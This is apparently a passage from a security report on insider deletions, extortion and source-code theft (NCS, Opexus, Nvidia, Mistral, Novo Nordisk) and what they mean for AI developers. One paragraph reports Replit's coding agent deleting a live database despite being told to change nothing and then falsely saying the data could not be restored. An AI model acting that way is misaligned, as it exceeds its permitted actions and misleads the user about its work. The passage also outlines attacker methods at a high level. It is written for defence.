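The former employee first logged back in 51 days after leaving. In *Insider threat*, the blogger Dissent (2024) quotes the broadcaster CNA's report of six logins in January 2023, one in February and 13 in March. The Norwegian outlet Digi.no reports in *Ødela 180 virtuelle servere* (2024) that he logged in as an administrator. If the whole team shared the administrator login, closing his personal account would not have kept him out.

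Nagaraju used the early visits to write and test deletion scripts, according to the Indian newspaper Udayavani. On 18 and 19 March, four months after his last day, he ran a script that deleted the 180 servers one at a time. His former colleagues found the system down the next day and tried to fix it before they realised that the servers no longer existed.

The deletion cost NCS about S$918,000 (US$678,000). Minh Nga (2024) reports in *Fired IT employee hacks firm, deletes servers, causes $700K loss* that the servers held no sensitive information and that NCS called them a "standalone test system". A system that no customer depends on, such as a research cluster, can therefore still be expensive to lose.

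In June 2024 a court sentenced Nagaraju to two years and eight months in prison. NDTV gives two years and six months, but the longer term is more likely to be correct because CNA, which reported on the case directly, and most other outlets give that figure.

### Opexus: one brother locked out, the other still connected

Opexus sells record-keeping software to more than 45 US federal agencies and hosts data for some of them. It hired the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter as engineers in 2023 and 2024. Bloomberg News' *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025) reports that a background check by one of those agencies later revealed the brothers' 2015 hacking convictions. Opexus fired both in a video meeting on 18 February 2025.

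The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives a timeline of what followed. At about 4:50 p.m. Opexus disabled Sohaib's Windows account and his VPN, the encrypted connection to the company's network. He tried to get in five minutes later and failed. Muneeb still had a connection and told his brother so. At 4:56 Muneeb opened a government database, blocked other users from changing it and deleted it. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases. He then copied 1,805 files belonging to a federal agency onto a USB drive.

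Mandiant, the security firm that Opexus's lawyers hired to investigate, counted fewer deleted databases and put the start of the deletions earlier. According to Bloomberg News, its report says that Muneeb deleted 34 while the meeting was still going on. If Mandiant is right, cutting off his access at the end of the meeting would have been too late. Ars Technica's *Twin brothers wipe 96 gov't databases minutes after being fired* (2026) points out that many US employers avoid this problem by disabling logins before they tell people they have lost their jobs.

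One affected agency compared the brothers' methods to those of state-backed hackers, but this seems to overstate their skill. The indictment says that three minutes after his first deletion, Muneeb asked an AI tool how to clear a database server's logs. He needed little skill because Opexus had already given him administrator access.

Opexus restored the databases of the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that manages federal property, from a backup made on 14 February. According to a letter from the National Archives (2025), everything entered between the backup and the deletion was permanently lost, along with the system's audit logs. GSA reported losing only records created on 18 February. The backup was four days old, but those days included a weekend and a public holiday, so GSA would have lost far more in a normal week. The Peace Corps' *ALERT TO OUR FOIA REQUESTERS REGARDING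 REQUESTS SUBMIITTED TUESDAY, FEBRUARY 18TH* asks everyone who filed a public-records request that day to resubmit it.

The financial cost is unclear. The indictment alleges a loss of at least $5,000, but that is a legal threshold and not an estimate of the damage.

Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. Sohaib also signed a plea agreement, but when the judge asked whhe was pleading guilty by his own choice, he said no. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia still let prosecutors use his signed statement of facts at trial. A jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and of password trafficking.

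The U.S. Department of Justice announced that Sohaib would be sentenced on 9 September and faced up to 21 years in prison. But its case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, updated in July, lists the next hearing as a sentencing on 16 December 2026. The page does not specify which brother the hearing is for, but it omits the September date, so the court may have moved Sohaib's sentencing. Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that Muneeb has sent handwritten letters from prison trying to withdraw his plea.

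### Which control would have stopped them

Three controls could have prevented or limited the damage. Immediate revocation cancels a person's access when they leave or just before. Two-person approval blocks a deletion until someone else approves it using a separate login. Delayed deletion, which Azure calls soft deletion, keeps deleted data recoverable for a set time.

| Case | Immediate revocation | Two-person approval | Delayed deletion |
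|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Would have stopped it, if it covered the AWS key | Would have stopped it, if the rule applied inside AWS | Would have shortened the outage |
| NCS | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it, unless he could also use a colleague's login | Would have let NCS restore the servers the next day |
| Opexus | Stopped Sohaib, and would have stopped Muneeb | Would have stopped Muneeb once Sohaib's account was closed | Would have saved the records from 18 February |

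Revoking access is the only control that would have been enough in every case, and at Opexus it worked on the one twin whose access the company revoked. CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins* quotes the company admitting that the terminations "were not handled in an appropriate manner".

Closing a former employee's account may leave them with working cloud keys, open connections and shared passwords. After his dismissal, Sohaib emailed federal employees claiming that everyone at Opexus used the same username and password for the databases. He had a grudge and the claim may be false, but a company that did share a password this way would have to change it each time someone left.

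Two-person approval also protects against people who still work for the company. It has to be built into the storage, since Ramesh could have bypassed a rule that existed only in Cisco's software. It fails if the two approvers collude. If the Akhters had acted before the meeting, each could have approved the other's deletions.

Delayed deletion can protect data even if nobody spots the culprit in advance. But anyone with permission to purge deleted data early can defeat it, so people who routinely delete data should not have that permission.

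Revoking access probably looks more effective here than it would across all insider attacks, because prosecuted cases are a biased sample. Prosecutors can easily show that a former employee had no right to log in, while a current employee who deletes a folder can call it a mistake. They also need a suspect and a victim willing to go to the police. NCS traced the internet addresses used in the attack, and the Akhters recorded themselves, according to Ars Technica's *Fired hacker twins forget to end Teams recording, capture own crimes* (2026). A more careful insider might never face charges, and a company that restored everything from backup might choose not to report the attack. Court records therefore cannot show how common these deletions are, or how many are carried out by current employees.

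### Why AI developers are exposed

AI researchers often need to save checkpoints in shared storage, continue training from a colleague's checkpoint and delete old ones to make room. On Linux, permission to add files to a folder normally includes permission to delete files from it, even other people's. Object storage has separate permissions for writing and deleting, but a user who can write can still replace a good file with a useless one. A developer that gives its researchers broad write access so they can work quickly may therefore also let each of them destroy the others' work.

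Mass deletion is also normal in AI research. Engineers start many short experiments, keep the few useful results and delete the rest. If each GPU in Llama 3's training saved its part of a checkpoint as one file, deleting one old checkpoint would remove more than 16,000 files. A run that saved a checkpoint and deleted an old one every five minutes would remove 4.7 million files a day. An alarm that counted deleted files would go off constantly, and engineers would soon ignore it.

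Monitoring which files a user deletes would be more useful. Deleting the newest checkpoint of an active run is unusual, and so is deleting files from many colleagues' projects in one session. An automatic system could block either action until someone reviewed it.

Developers could also divide their storage into a working area and a protected area. Researchers could delete anything in the working area without approval, but deletions would take effect only after about a week. For a run like Llama 3's that saved a checkpoint every five minutes, the deleted checkpoints awaiting removal would take up about 11.5 petabytes, or 5% of Meta's storage. A separate account would copy the checkpoints worth keeping into the protected area, where deletion would need a second person's approval. Deletions there would be rare, so the approver would have time to read each request. If the deletions from every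 experiment needed approval, approvers would probably start agreeing without reading the requests.

Coding agents can cause the same damage by accident, because they often work with the permissions of the person who started them. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted the live database of an application he was building, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones. Revoking access would not have helped, since Lemkin had given the agent access on purpose. Delaying deletions protects against an agent's mistakes as well as it does against former employees, but requiring approval works only if the agent can't approve its own requests. An agent that helps with training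 should therefore have its own login, without permission to delete or overwrite the checkpoints its user wants to keep.

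## The 2022 extortion of Nvidia and its demand for open-source drivers

Lapsus$, a criminal group, stole data from the chipmaker Nvidia in February 2022. Unlike the engineers in the earlier cases, who wanted nothing from their former employers, the group made demands. It first told Nvidia to remove a restriction from its graphics cards, then to publish the source code of its drivers, the software that lets a computer use the cards. It threatened to publish Nvidia's chip designs if the company refused.

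### From the theft to the deadline

Nvidia became aware of the intrusion on 23 February, according to its *Security Notice* (2022). SecurityWeek treats that as the day of the attack, but the thieves may have got in earlier. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and the first press report of the intrusion, on 25 February, included speculation about a link with the war, according to HotHardware's *Hackers Threaten NVIDIA With 1TB Data Leak*. On 26 February, Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and said it had taken a terabyte of data.

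The group also complained that Nvidia had hacked it in return and put ransomware on the group's machines. Nobody has confirmed this. Security Affairs quotes a message in which the group added that it had a backup of the stolen data, though that claim may have been a bluff.

The first public demand concerned Lite Hash Rate, or LHR, a limit that Nvidia had built into its gaming cards in 2021 to slow cryptocurrency mining, so that miners would stop buying up cards meant for gamers. Sophos reproduces the group's message, which threatened to leak a folder of hardware files unless Nvidia removed the limit from all its 30-series cards. HotHardware reports that the group was also trying to sell the data back to Nvidia for an unspecified sum, so money may have been part of the plan from the start.

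On 1 March the group added a larger demand. Forkast quotes it telling Nvidia to make its drivers for Windows, macOS and Linux completely open-source "from now on and forever", which would let anyone use, change and share the code. Computing's *Hackers warn Nvidia to open-source their GPU drivers or face data leak* quotes the group's threat to release the complete files for Nvidia's chips if it refused. The group gave Nvidia until Friday 4 March, which was very little time even to check which parts of its drivers belonged to other firms.

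Digital Trends reports that the hardware folder was 250 gigabytes, again by the group's own account. It also describes a tool that the group said could bypass the mining limit without changing a card's built-in software (firmware). The group offered to sell a way around the limit for $1 million and a share of the proceeds. The group's demand to Nvidia was not for money, but the group could still hope to profit from this sale if Nvidia refused, because nobody would pay to bypass a limit that Nvidia had already removed.

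### What the group published

Nvidia did not comply. PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials* reports that the group then leaked the credentials of more than 71,000 employees. Nvidia had fewer than 23,000 employees at the time, so the figure probably includes former staff or people with several accounts. The group also claimed to have leaked the source code of DLSS, Nvidia's software for improving game images with a neural network. Of the items known to have leaked, the DLSS code is the closest to a model artifact.

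Nvidia publicly confirmed that the thieves had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information, but did not say how much. It said it had strengthened its network, hired outside experts and told the police. It made every employee change their password and did not expect any disruption to its business.

The deadline passed without the large release the group had promised. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) notes that the group posted few updates afterwards, apart from a leak of Samsung's data. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) puts the total released from Nvidia at about 150 gigabytes, or 15% of the claimed terabyte. If that figure and the size the group gave for the hardware folder are both right, the group never published the whole folder.

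The group may have exaggerated what it had, or lost interest. Another possible reason is that British police arrested seven people in connection with Lapsus$ on 24 March, less than three weeks after the deadline. A London jury found in August 2023 that two teenagers had carried out hacks as part of the group.

### How Lapsus$ got into companies

The Cyber Safety Review Board was a panel of government and industry experts that studied major cyberattacks. It counted eight to ten known members of Lapsus$ in April 2022, mainly in the UK and Brazil. Lapsus$ broke into some of the best-defended companies in the world without using any previously unknown software flaw.

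Members of Lapsus$ and related groups usually broke in by taking over a person's account. They bought stolen passwords, or phoned a help desk, pretended to be an employee and asked for a new password. When an account required a second login factor, they sent its owner repeated approval requests, sometimes late at night, until the owner accepted one. They also persuaded or bribed phone company staff to move a victim's number to a SIM card they controlled, which let them receive the victim's login codes. Lapsus$ advertised payments of up to $20,000 a week for access to several phone companies.

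Once inside, these attackers searched for passwords that employees had written down. They found administrators' passwords in a spreadsheet and AWS access keys in Slack messages. An AI developer whose engineers share storage keys in chat could lose its checkpoints the same way, because Codefinger needed only one such key to encrypt a victim's files.

The Board studied several overlapping groups together and did not try to settle which one carried out each attack, so its findings do not establish how Lapsus$ entered Nvidia. The companies that best resisted these groups used an app or a physical token for the second login factor and detected suspicious logins quickly. The Board recommends going further, with login methods that do not work on a fake website.

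Companies also needed a separate way to communicate during an attack. Lapsus$ joined some victims' internal channels while they were responding, and once took over a shared screen and deleted resources while the responders watched. If an AI developer discussed a ransom demand on its ordinary chat system, the attacker might be able to read the discussion.

Lapsus$ ran a public channel on the messaging service Telegram, where it announced thefts to tens of thousands of followers and let them vote on its next target. It said its only motive was profit, but the Board also lists notoriety, amusement and ideology as plausible motives. The FBI told the Board it had found no evidence that anyone paid the group, but other experts said some victims had. According to the Board, the group demanded payment but rarely followed up before moving on. This behaviour fits a group seeking attention better than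 one that depended on ransoms.

### Nvidia's signature on other people's malware

The leak most clearly harmed people who had no part in the dispute. The published files included two code-signing certificates, which companies use to prove that a program is theirs and has not been altered. Anyone who downloaded them could make malware look like Nvidia's software. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) reports that the first malware samples signed with them appeared one day after the leak.

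Both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, so TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* (2022) is misleading when it calls them valid. Windows still accepted them for drivers, because Microsoft makes an exception so that old hardware keeps working after its driver's certificate expires. Secure Boot, which checks software as a computer starts, would normally have blocked them. However, it exempts certificates created before 29 July 2015, and one of Nvidia's was created two days before that date.

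Nvidia advised people not to trust expired certificates. The advice is sound, but few users can follow it because Windows decides for them whether to trust a certificate. Microsoft could block the certificates, though ThreatDown says this might also block genuine Nvidia drivers. In the meantime, a Microsoft security executive published guidance to help administrators control which Nvidia drivers their machines load.

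SC Media, citing the security company CrowdStrike, reports that a group called Scattered Spider later used certificates stolen from Nvidia and another company to sign a malicious driver meant to disable security software. Nobody has published a count of the victims of malware signed this way, so the extent of the harm is unknown. The harm from the leaked source code is even harder to establish.

### The open-source code of May 2022

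On 11 May 2022, about two months after the deadline, Nvidia published the source code of its Linux kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside the core of the operating system. This was much less than Lapsus$ had demanded. Nvidia kept its Windows drivers closed-source, along with the parts of the Linux driver that run outside the kernel.

Nvidia said the release would integrate its drivers more closely with Linux and make problems easier to debug. Its announcement did not mention the theft. No public evidence shows that the extortion caused the release or affected its timing, and the dates alone are not enough to determine whether it did.

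### Sony Pictures and Ashley Madison

Two earlier cases show what can happen when a company gives way and when it refuses.

In November 2014, attackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace wiped thousands of computers at Sony Pictures and began publishing its emails and unreleased films. They had asked for money a few days earlier. In December they demanded that Sony withdraw *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader, and threatened violence against cinemas that showed it. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied involvement.

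When the large cinema chains pulled out, Sony cancelled the release. The attackers called this wise, then went further and demanded that Sony never release the film in any form. Six days after the cancellation, Sony changed its mind and released the film online and in several hundred independent cinemas. The attackers had wiped Sony's computers before they made the demand, so nothing Sony did in response could have restored them.

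Ashley Madison was a dating website for people who wanted affairs. In July 2015 a group called the Impact Team threatened to publish all the customer records of Ashley Madison and a sister site unless their owner, Avid Life Media, closed both permanently. The group accused the company of charging customers to delete their profiles and then keeping some of their data. Avid Life Media kept both sites open. About a month later the group published records covering roughly 36 million accounts, exposing the customers it said the company had cheated. The chief executive left soon afterwards, but the site survived.

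The Impact Team carried out its threat fully, while Lapsus$ seems to have carried out only part of its own, so victims can't predict what will happen if they refuse. But Avid Life Media had little to gain by giving in, even if it fully believed the threat, because closing the site would have ended most of its business.

### When a concession is worth making

That reasoning can be written as a simple comparison. Let L be the loss if the attacker publishes the stolen files, p the chance of publication if the company refuses, and q the chance if it complies. Let C be the cost of the concession itself. Refusing costs p × L on average, and complying costs C + q × L, so complying is cheaper only if

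C < (p − q) × L

Suppose publication would cost the company $100 million, and the company thinks publication is 80% likely if it refuses and 30% likely if it concedes. It should give up at most $50 million. If the attackers have already published half of the damaging files, L includes only the remaining harm, and the limit falls to $25 million.

The same comparison applies to an ordinary ransom, where C is the price. But a criminal who wants money can lower the price until the victim accepts. A company told to open-source its drivers can offer to release some of them, as Nvidia might have done with its Linux drivers, but it cannot know how much the attacker would value the offer.

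The chance q is also harder to reduce. Unlike a ransomware gang, a group that wants attention doesn't depend on future victims' trust. It gets attention from the break-in and the leak, and may lose little by publishing after the company has complied. However, a group that hopes to force changes on many companies also needs them to believe that complying works. Lapsus$ gave little sign of caring about this. The Board found that such groups' demands often lacked coordination, and that attacks on famous targets built Lapsus$'s reputation among criminals.

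Unlike a secret ransom, a public concession also shows other criminals that the company gives in to threats. C should include the harm from encouraging them.

How much C matters depends partly on whether the company can take the concession back.

| Concession | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|
| Removing the mining limit | In part, since owners could refuse an update that restored it |
| Publishing driver code under an open-source licence | No, because other people keep their copies and the right to use them |
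| Withdrawing a film | Yes, as Sony did |
| Closing a website | Yes, though customers may not return |
| Releasing a model's weights | No |
| Withdrawing a model from use | Yes, if the company still has the weights |

A demand can also become pointless while the company is considering it. Lapsus$ demanded that Nvidia remove its limit on cryptocurrency mining, which mainly targeted Ethereum. Less than seven months later, in September 2022, Ethereum ended mining.

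### A demand to release or withdraw a model

No AI developer is known to have faced such a demand over its weights, but an attacker who believes powerful models should belong to everyone might steal a developer's weights and threaten to publish them unless the developer releases them officially.

Complying would make no sense here, because the developer would cause all of L with certainty to avoid a chance of it. C would be at least as large as L, and p − q can never be more than 1, so complying can never lead to a smaller expected loss than refusing. Safety training and a licence might make an official release less harmful than a leak, which is the strongest argument for complying, but other people can remove safety training from weights they hold, and criminals ignore licences. If the developer released a safer model instead, the attacker would still have the original and could say that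 the demand had not been met.

The choice is harder if the attacker holds something else, such as users' private conversations, and threatens to publish it unless the developer releases the weights. A company that counted only its own losses might rather release an ageing model than face its customers' anger. But much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who have no part in the negotiation. The attacker could also publish the conversations after the release, when the developer could no longer recall the weights. Whether the law would treat such a release as a ransom payment is a separate question.

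A demand to withdraw a model gives the developer more options. It can switch the model off, change its passwords and warn the people affected, then switch the model back on. At the illustrative $7 million a day used earlier, a month-long shutdown would cost roughly $200 million. The attacker could repeat the threat whenever the model returned. If the stolen files include the weights, the attacker can also keep running the model while it is unavailable to paying customers.

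The developer should not agree to delete the weights as proof that the model is gone, because the attacker might then have the only copy.

An attacker's demand will sometimes have merit. An activist who breaks in and finds evidence that a model is dangerous may demand its withdrawal, and the evidence could be good even though the break-in was a crime. The developer has to judge the evidence as it would if an employee had reported it, and withdraw the model if the danger is real. It should keep a dated record of its reasons, because outsiders will otherwise find it hard to tell whether it withdrew the model for safety or gave in to the attacker.

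## The 2026 extortion of Mistral AI and Novo Nordisk

In May and June 2026, two criminal groups demanded money for files copied from companies that train AI models. TeamPCP wanted $25,000 for source code belonging to Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. FulcrumSec wanted $25 million from Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company that makes Ozempic, for data that it says included 33 trained models. Neither group is known to have encrypted or deleted anything, so backups would not have helped either company.

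### How the worm reached Mistral

TeamPCP, the group blamed for CanisterWorm, is a loose network. The Google analyst Austin Larsen describes it in KrebsOnSecurity's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) as a community of skilled individuals with one clear centre. In March 2026, TeamPCP planted malware in LiteLLM, a free program that connects software to more than 100 language models, and collected keys and other secrets from over 2,500 organisations. Its worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, resembles the Shai-Hulud worms described earlier. The Aikido researcher Charlie Eriksen says in Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) that TeamPCP copied the original worm, but that there is no sign the group wrote it.

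In May the worm spread through TanStack, a collection of free software for building user interfaces. The attackers hijacked the system that publishes TanStack's updates. The infected packages therefore carried a valid certificate of origin, according to Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI*. A company that checked the certificate before installing would have accepted the malware, because the certificate confirmed only that the package came from TanStack's publishing system, not who controlled that system.

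The worm infected a Mistral developer's device, which led to the release of infected versions of the software that customers use to connect to Mistral's models. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) explains that the JavaScript versions did nothing because a file was missing. The Python version collected credentials from Linux computers that loaded it. Mistral's advisory says the infected versions were online for only a few hours. Clubic reports that the malware also hides in the settings of coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and restarts when the programmer opens one. Removing the package may therefore not be enough to clean a computer.

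### What TeamPCP offered and what Mistral confirmed

Within days, TeamPCP advertised about 450 of Mistral's repositories on a criminal forum. The repositories, which hold each project's code and its history, came to about 5 gigabytes. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the price was negotiable, that only one buyer would get the files and that Mistral could bid. The group would publish everything for free if nobody bought the files within a week. CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026) reports that the group would delete its copy if Mistral paid.

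The group said the files included code for training, fine-tuning, testing and running models, some of it for future projects. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* lists 24 repository names from the post, including "mistral-finetune-internal", "mistral-inference-internal" and "chatbot-security-evaluation". Another, "pfizer-rfp-2025", suggests a bid for work from the drug company Pfizer. The post contained no sample of the code.

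Mistral confirmed that the attackers had compromised a code management system, but said the affected repositories were not part of its core code. It also said the attackers had not reached its hosted services, user data, or research and testing environments. A spokesperson said the attackers had sent an extract from one repository, which contained code for managing customers, subscriptions and billing.

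The two accounts could both be true, because Mistral has not said what it counts as core. A repository can be unimportant to the company's main products and still contain useful fine-tuning code. The billing code in the extract supports Mistral's account, since it reveals little about how to train a model. The repository names support TeamPCP's, but a name is weak evidence of what a repository contains, and a seller will advertise the most impressive names. Mistral also has an interest in making the theft sound small. Its advisory reports no effect on its "global infrastructure" and does not mention stolen repositories.

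The archive was too small to hold a frontier model, and TeamPCP did not claim to have one. The archive's five gigabytes average about 11 megabytes for each of the 450 repositories, which is plausible for code. At 2 bytes per weight, five gigabytes could hold a model of about 2.5 billion weights, but only if the archive contained nothing else.

### OpenAI and Grafana Labs

The same campaign reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the attackers got into some of the company's internal repositories but took only a limited number of credentials. The company found no sign that they had used those credentials or copied any code.

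Those repositories also held the certificates that OpenAI used to sign its apps. OpenAI replaced them as a precaution against the kind of misuse that followed the Nvidia leak. It arranged for Macs to block by default any new apps signed with the old certificate, and gave users until 12 June to update OpenAI's apps. Cancelling the certificate immediately might have stopped some customers from opening them.

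OpenAI had already begun rolling out a setting that delays the installation of newly published packages, but the two infected devices did not have it yet. The infected Mistral packages were online for only a few hours, so a one-day delay would have avoided them.

On 11 May the worm stole some credentials from Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The company replaced them but missed one, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). Three days later someone used that credential to start copying all of the company's repositories, and then demanded money to keep the code private. Grafana refused, citing FBI guidance. Its engineers scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering and reviewed thousands of changes. Neither they nor Mandiant found altered code in the products its customers use.

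### FulcrumSec and Novo Nordisk

FulcrumSec appeared in autumn 2025. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) reports that the group usually gets in through exposed passwords and keys, unpatched software or badly configured storage, and that it claims to have broken into 25 organisations. The person behind it helped run a chat server that TeamPCP also used, so the two groups had contact, but this does not show that they cooperated on either theft.

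The group says it entered Novo Nordisk's systems in March with an access token for GitHub, the service where the company kept its code. According to SecurityWeek's *Cybercrime Group Claims Novo Nordisk Hack*, the group used the token to copy repositories and found more credentials in them. Paubox instead says the attack began with secrets left in the code of two Novo websites. Both accounts could be true if one of those secrets was the token.

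The group says it moved from GitHub into Novo's accounts on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds and on Hugging Face. Information Age's *Ozempic maker Novo Nordisk hit with US25m ransom* reports the group's claim that Novo's security team detected it in GitHub after about two weeks but never noticed it in Hugging Face. The models and datasets on Hugging Face made up 1.06 of the 1.3 terabytes it claims to have taken.

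Novo disclosed an intrusion on 11 June, and FulcrumSec says the company then stopped replying to the group. On 16 June the group published 264 gigabytes of data and said that Novo had refused to pay. It also released three models as samples: one for chemical structures, one for images of cells, and one for both chemicals and peptides. A later release contained what the group says are 30 AI models and 70 datasets, including about half a terabyte of microscope images. With the three samples, the total matches the 33 models the group first claimed, but the datasets are five short of the 75 it claimed.

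| Subject | What Novo confirmed | What only FulcrumSec claims |
|---|---|---|
| The intrusion | Someone entered a limited number of internal systems | It got in with a GitHub token and stayed for more than two months |
| The amount copied | Some non-public data, with no figure | 1.3 terabytes in about 700,000 files |
| Personal data | Trial data without patients' names, and possibly contact details of healthcare professionals | Further records on employees, doctors and researchers |
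| AI files | Nothing specific | 33 models and 75 datasets |

Novo has not confirmed the amount of data or the kinds of files that the group lists, according to The Next Web's *Hacking group claims it breached Novo Nordisk and demanded $25m*. Reuters could not immediately verify the published data either. But its report, carried by Insurance Journal as *Hacking Group Claims Major Hack of Novo Nordisk and Attempted $25M Extortion* (2026), quotes a researcher who follows FulcrumSec and considers its claims usually reliable. Publishing the models is also better evidence than TeamPCP's list of names, because specialists can test whether the models work as described, though only Novo can compare them with the originals.

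Novo also faced a $50 million demand over a separate, smaller theft, in which FulcrumSec denies involvement. Novo reportedly refused to pay that demand too. Paying either attacker would not have affected the data the other held.

### A thousandfold difference in price

FulcrumSec asked for a thousand times as much for Novo's data as TeamPCP did for Mistral's. Per gigabyte, it asked for only about four times as much, at about $19,000 compared with $5,000. Neither group is known to have received any money for these files, so these are only asking prices.

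TeamPCP may ask for low prices from all its victims. Hackread reports that in the same month the group asked $95,000 for 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. That is $25 each, compared with about $56 each for Mistral's. Microsoft owns GitHub, so a group that priced by what its victims could afford would have asked for far more.

TeamPCP also had other things to sell, as Australian police estimate that the whole campaign stole more than 500,000 credentials. The group ran a contest with a $1,000 prize for attacks using its worm, and said it would buy any useful access that contestants obtained. With so many victims, a quick sale may have suited it better than weeks of negotiation with one of them.

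The two groups were also selling to different customers. TeamPCP offered the code on a forum, where the price depends on what it is worth to another criminal or to a company willing to risk prosecution. It promised the buyer the only copy, but the buyer could not check this and would probably pay only what the files were worth if others had them too. FulcrumSec demanded payment from Novo, which had the most to lose because it faced possible lawsuits over trial data and the loss of its lead on unreleased drugs. FulcrumSec's price therefore covered much more than AI models.

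Uren reports that FulcrumSec uses AI to analyse the data it steals and to justify the price it demands. The group claimed to have used another victim's OpenAI key to pay for a summary of that victim's data. It said that a team of AI agents had examined Novo's models and that the stolen data could save a competitor three to five years of work. By the second release, the group had raised this estimate to a decade. It also admitted that it did not understand 99% of what the models could do, so its estimates are closer to advertising than to a valuation.

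Under the comparison in the previous section, a payment is worthwhile only if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. If a promise to delete the data lowered the chance of publication by 10 percentage points, paying $25,000 would make sense if publication would cost Mistral more than $250,000, and paying $25 million would make sense if it would cost Novo more than $250 million. Publication could well have cost Mistral more than $250,000. But an attacker who gets $25,000 easily can come back and ask for more, and Mistral could not have known whether the first payment had achieved anything.

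### Why nobody can check a deletion

A victim can test a decryption key but cannot confirm that attackers have deleted stolen data, because they could have kept a copy on another disk, in a cloud account or on a friend's computer.

Thieves can prove that they have a file by answering questions about its contents, but they cannot prove that they no longer have it, because those who kept a copy can give the same answers as those who did not. The video that AT&T reportedly received could not prove that the thief had kept no copy either.

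Engineers can verify deletion in one special case, when they know exactly how much memory a small device has. They fill all of it with random data, then have the device send the data back. If it returns every byte, it has no room left for the old contents. This method doesn't work on criminals, because nobody knows how much storage they have, and 5 gigabytes fits on a memory card.

Even an honest promise would not bind the other members of a network like TeamPCP. In its timeline, Grafana refers separately to the worm's operators and to the person who demanded a ransom, which suggests that stolen credentials may have passed between criminals. FulcrumSec said that, after consulting "friends", it decided to publish Novo's models instead of selling them to interested Chinese buyers. It says it is withholding some personal and factory data to avoid harming people, but it still has that data and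 could change its mind.

In September, a seller using the name "mrwho" posted a second offer of Mistral's code, on the 16th or 17th depending on the report. Mistral denied any intrusion into its systems, according to *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026). *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) points out that the repository names overlapped with those from May.

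If these were the files from May, at least one copy still existed four months later, even though police in Australia had arrested two alleged TeamPCP members on 26 August and seized their devices. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that the men face 14 charges between them, and no court has yet decided whether they are guilty.

TeamPCP had offered to delete the files only if Mistral paid, and there is no public evidence that Mistral did, so the September offer does not show that the group broke a promise. The seller could be a member of the group, someone who bought the files, or someone who downloaded them if TeamPCP carried out its threat to publish. The offer could also be a fraud, because the press printed two dozen of the repository names in May and anyone could have copied them into an advertisement.

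The dates of the files would help settle whether there was a second theft. Code that Mistral's engineers wrote in June or later could not have come from the May attack, so it would point to a new intrusion or to a credential that Mistral missed, as Grafana did. If the newest file dated from early May, Mistral's denial would be much more convincing. Mistral is best placed to check because it can compare a sample with its own records and spot a false date.

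This uncertainty may partly explain why a smaller share of data extortion victims now pay. Uren reports this decline but gives no reason for it.

### Whether these cases include stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Weights had leaked before then through people who had permission to use them. Someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online in March 2023, after the company had shared it with researchers. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older Mistral model.

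The 2026 theft from Mistral does not change the finding, because it involved code. The Novo case comes closer because, if the published models are genuine, an outsider broke into a company, stole trained weights and used them for extortion. Novo has confirmed that someone copied its data, but not that the data included models, so the theft of weights is credible but unconfirmed.

Even a confirmed theft from Novo would be weak evidence about the security of frontier models, because Novo's models are much smaller, specialised tools for drug research. The second release came to about 1.05 terabytes, and microscope images took up roughly half of it. The 30 models and all the other datasets fit in the rest, so the models together must be smaller than Llama 3 405B, whose weights take up 810 gigabytes. Novo's models are most useful to someone who can make and test drugs, whereas almost anyone with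 the hardware to run a stolen frontier model would find it useful.

For a frontier developer, the method of the attack matters more than the models involved. If FulcrumSec's description is right, it used a single token to find other credentials, then copied more than a terabyte from Hugging Face unnoticed, which is more data than the full weights of Llama 3 405B. The Hugging Face account was outside the company's own network, so an egress limit on that network would not have covered it. The same was true in the Snowflake thefts.

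Publicly confirmed cases are also a poor measure of how often weight theft occurs, because they exclude any theft by a state that quietly copies weights for its own use.

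## The measured harm of source-code leaks

When TeamPCP offered to sell Mistral's repositories, the company had to judge how much harm their publication would do. The best available guide is what happened to other companies after thieves took their source code. Games and streaming companies are a useful comparison because they spend years developing valuable software and several have had it stolen.

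### Four thefts

In February 2021, a ransomware attack hit CD Projekt, the Polish studio that makes *Cyberpunk 2077* and *The Witcher*. The attacker also copied the source code of several games, including an unreleased version of *The Witcher 3*, and threatened to leak the code. Pruchnicka (2021) reports that the company refused to negotiate.

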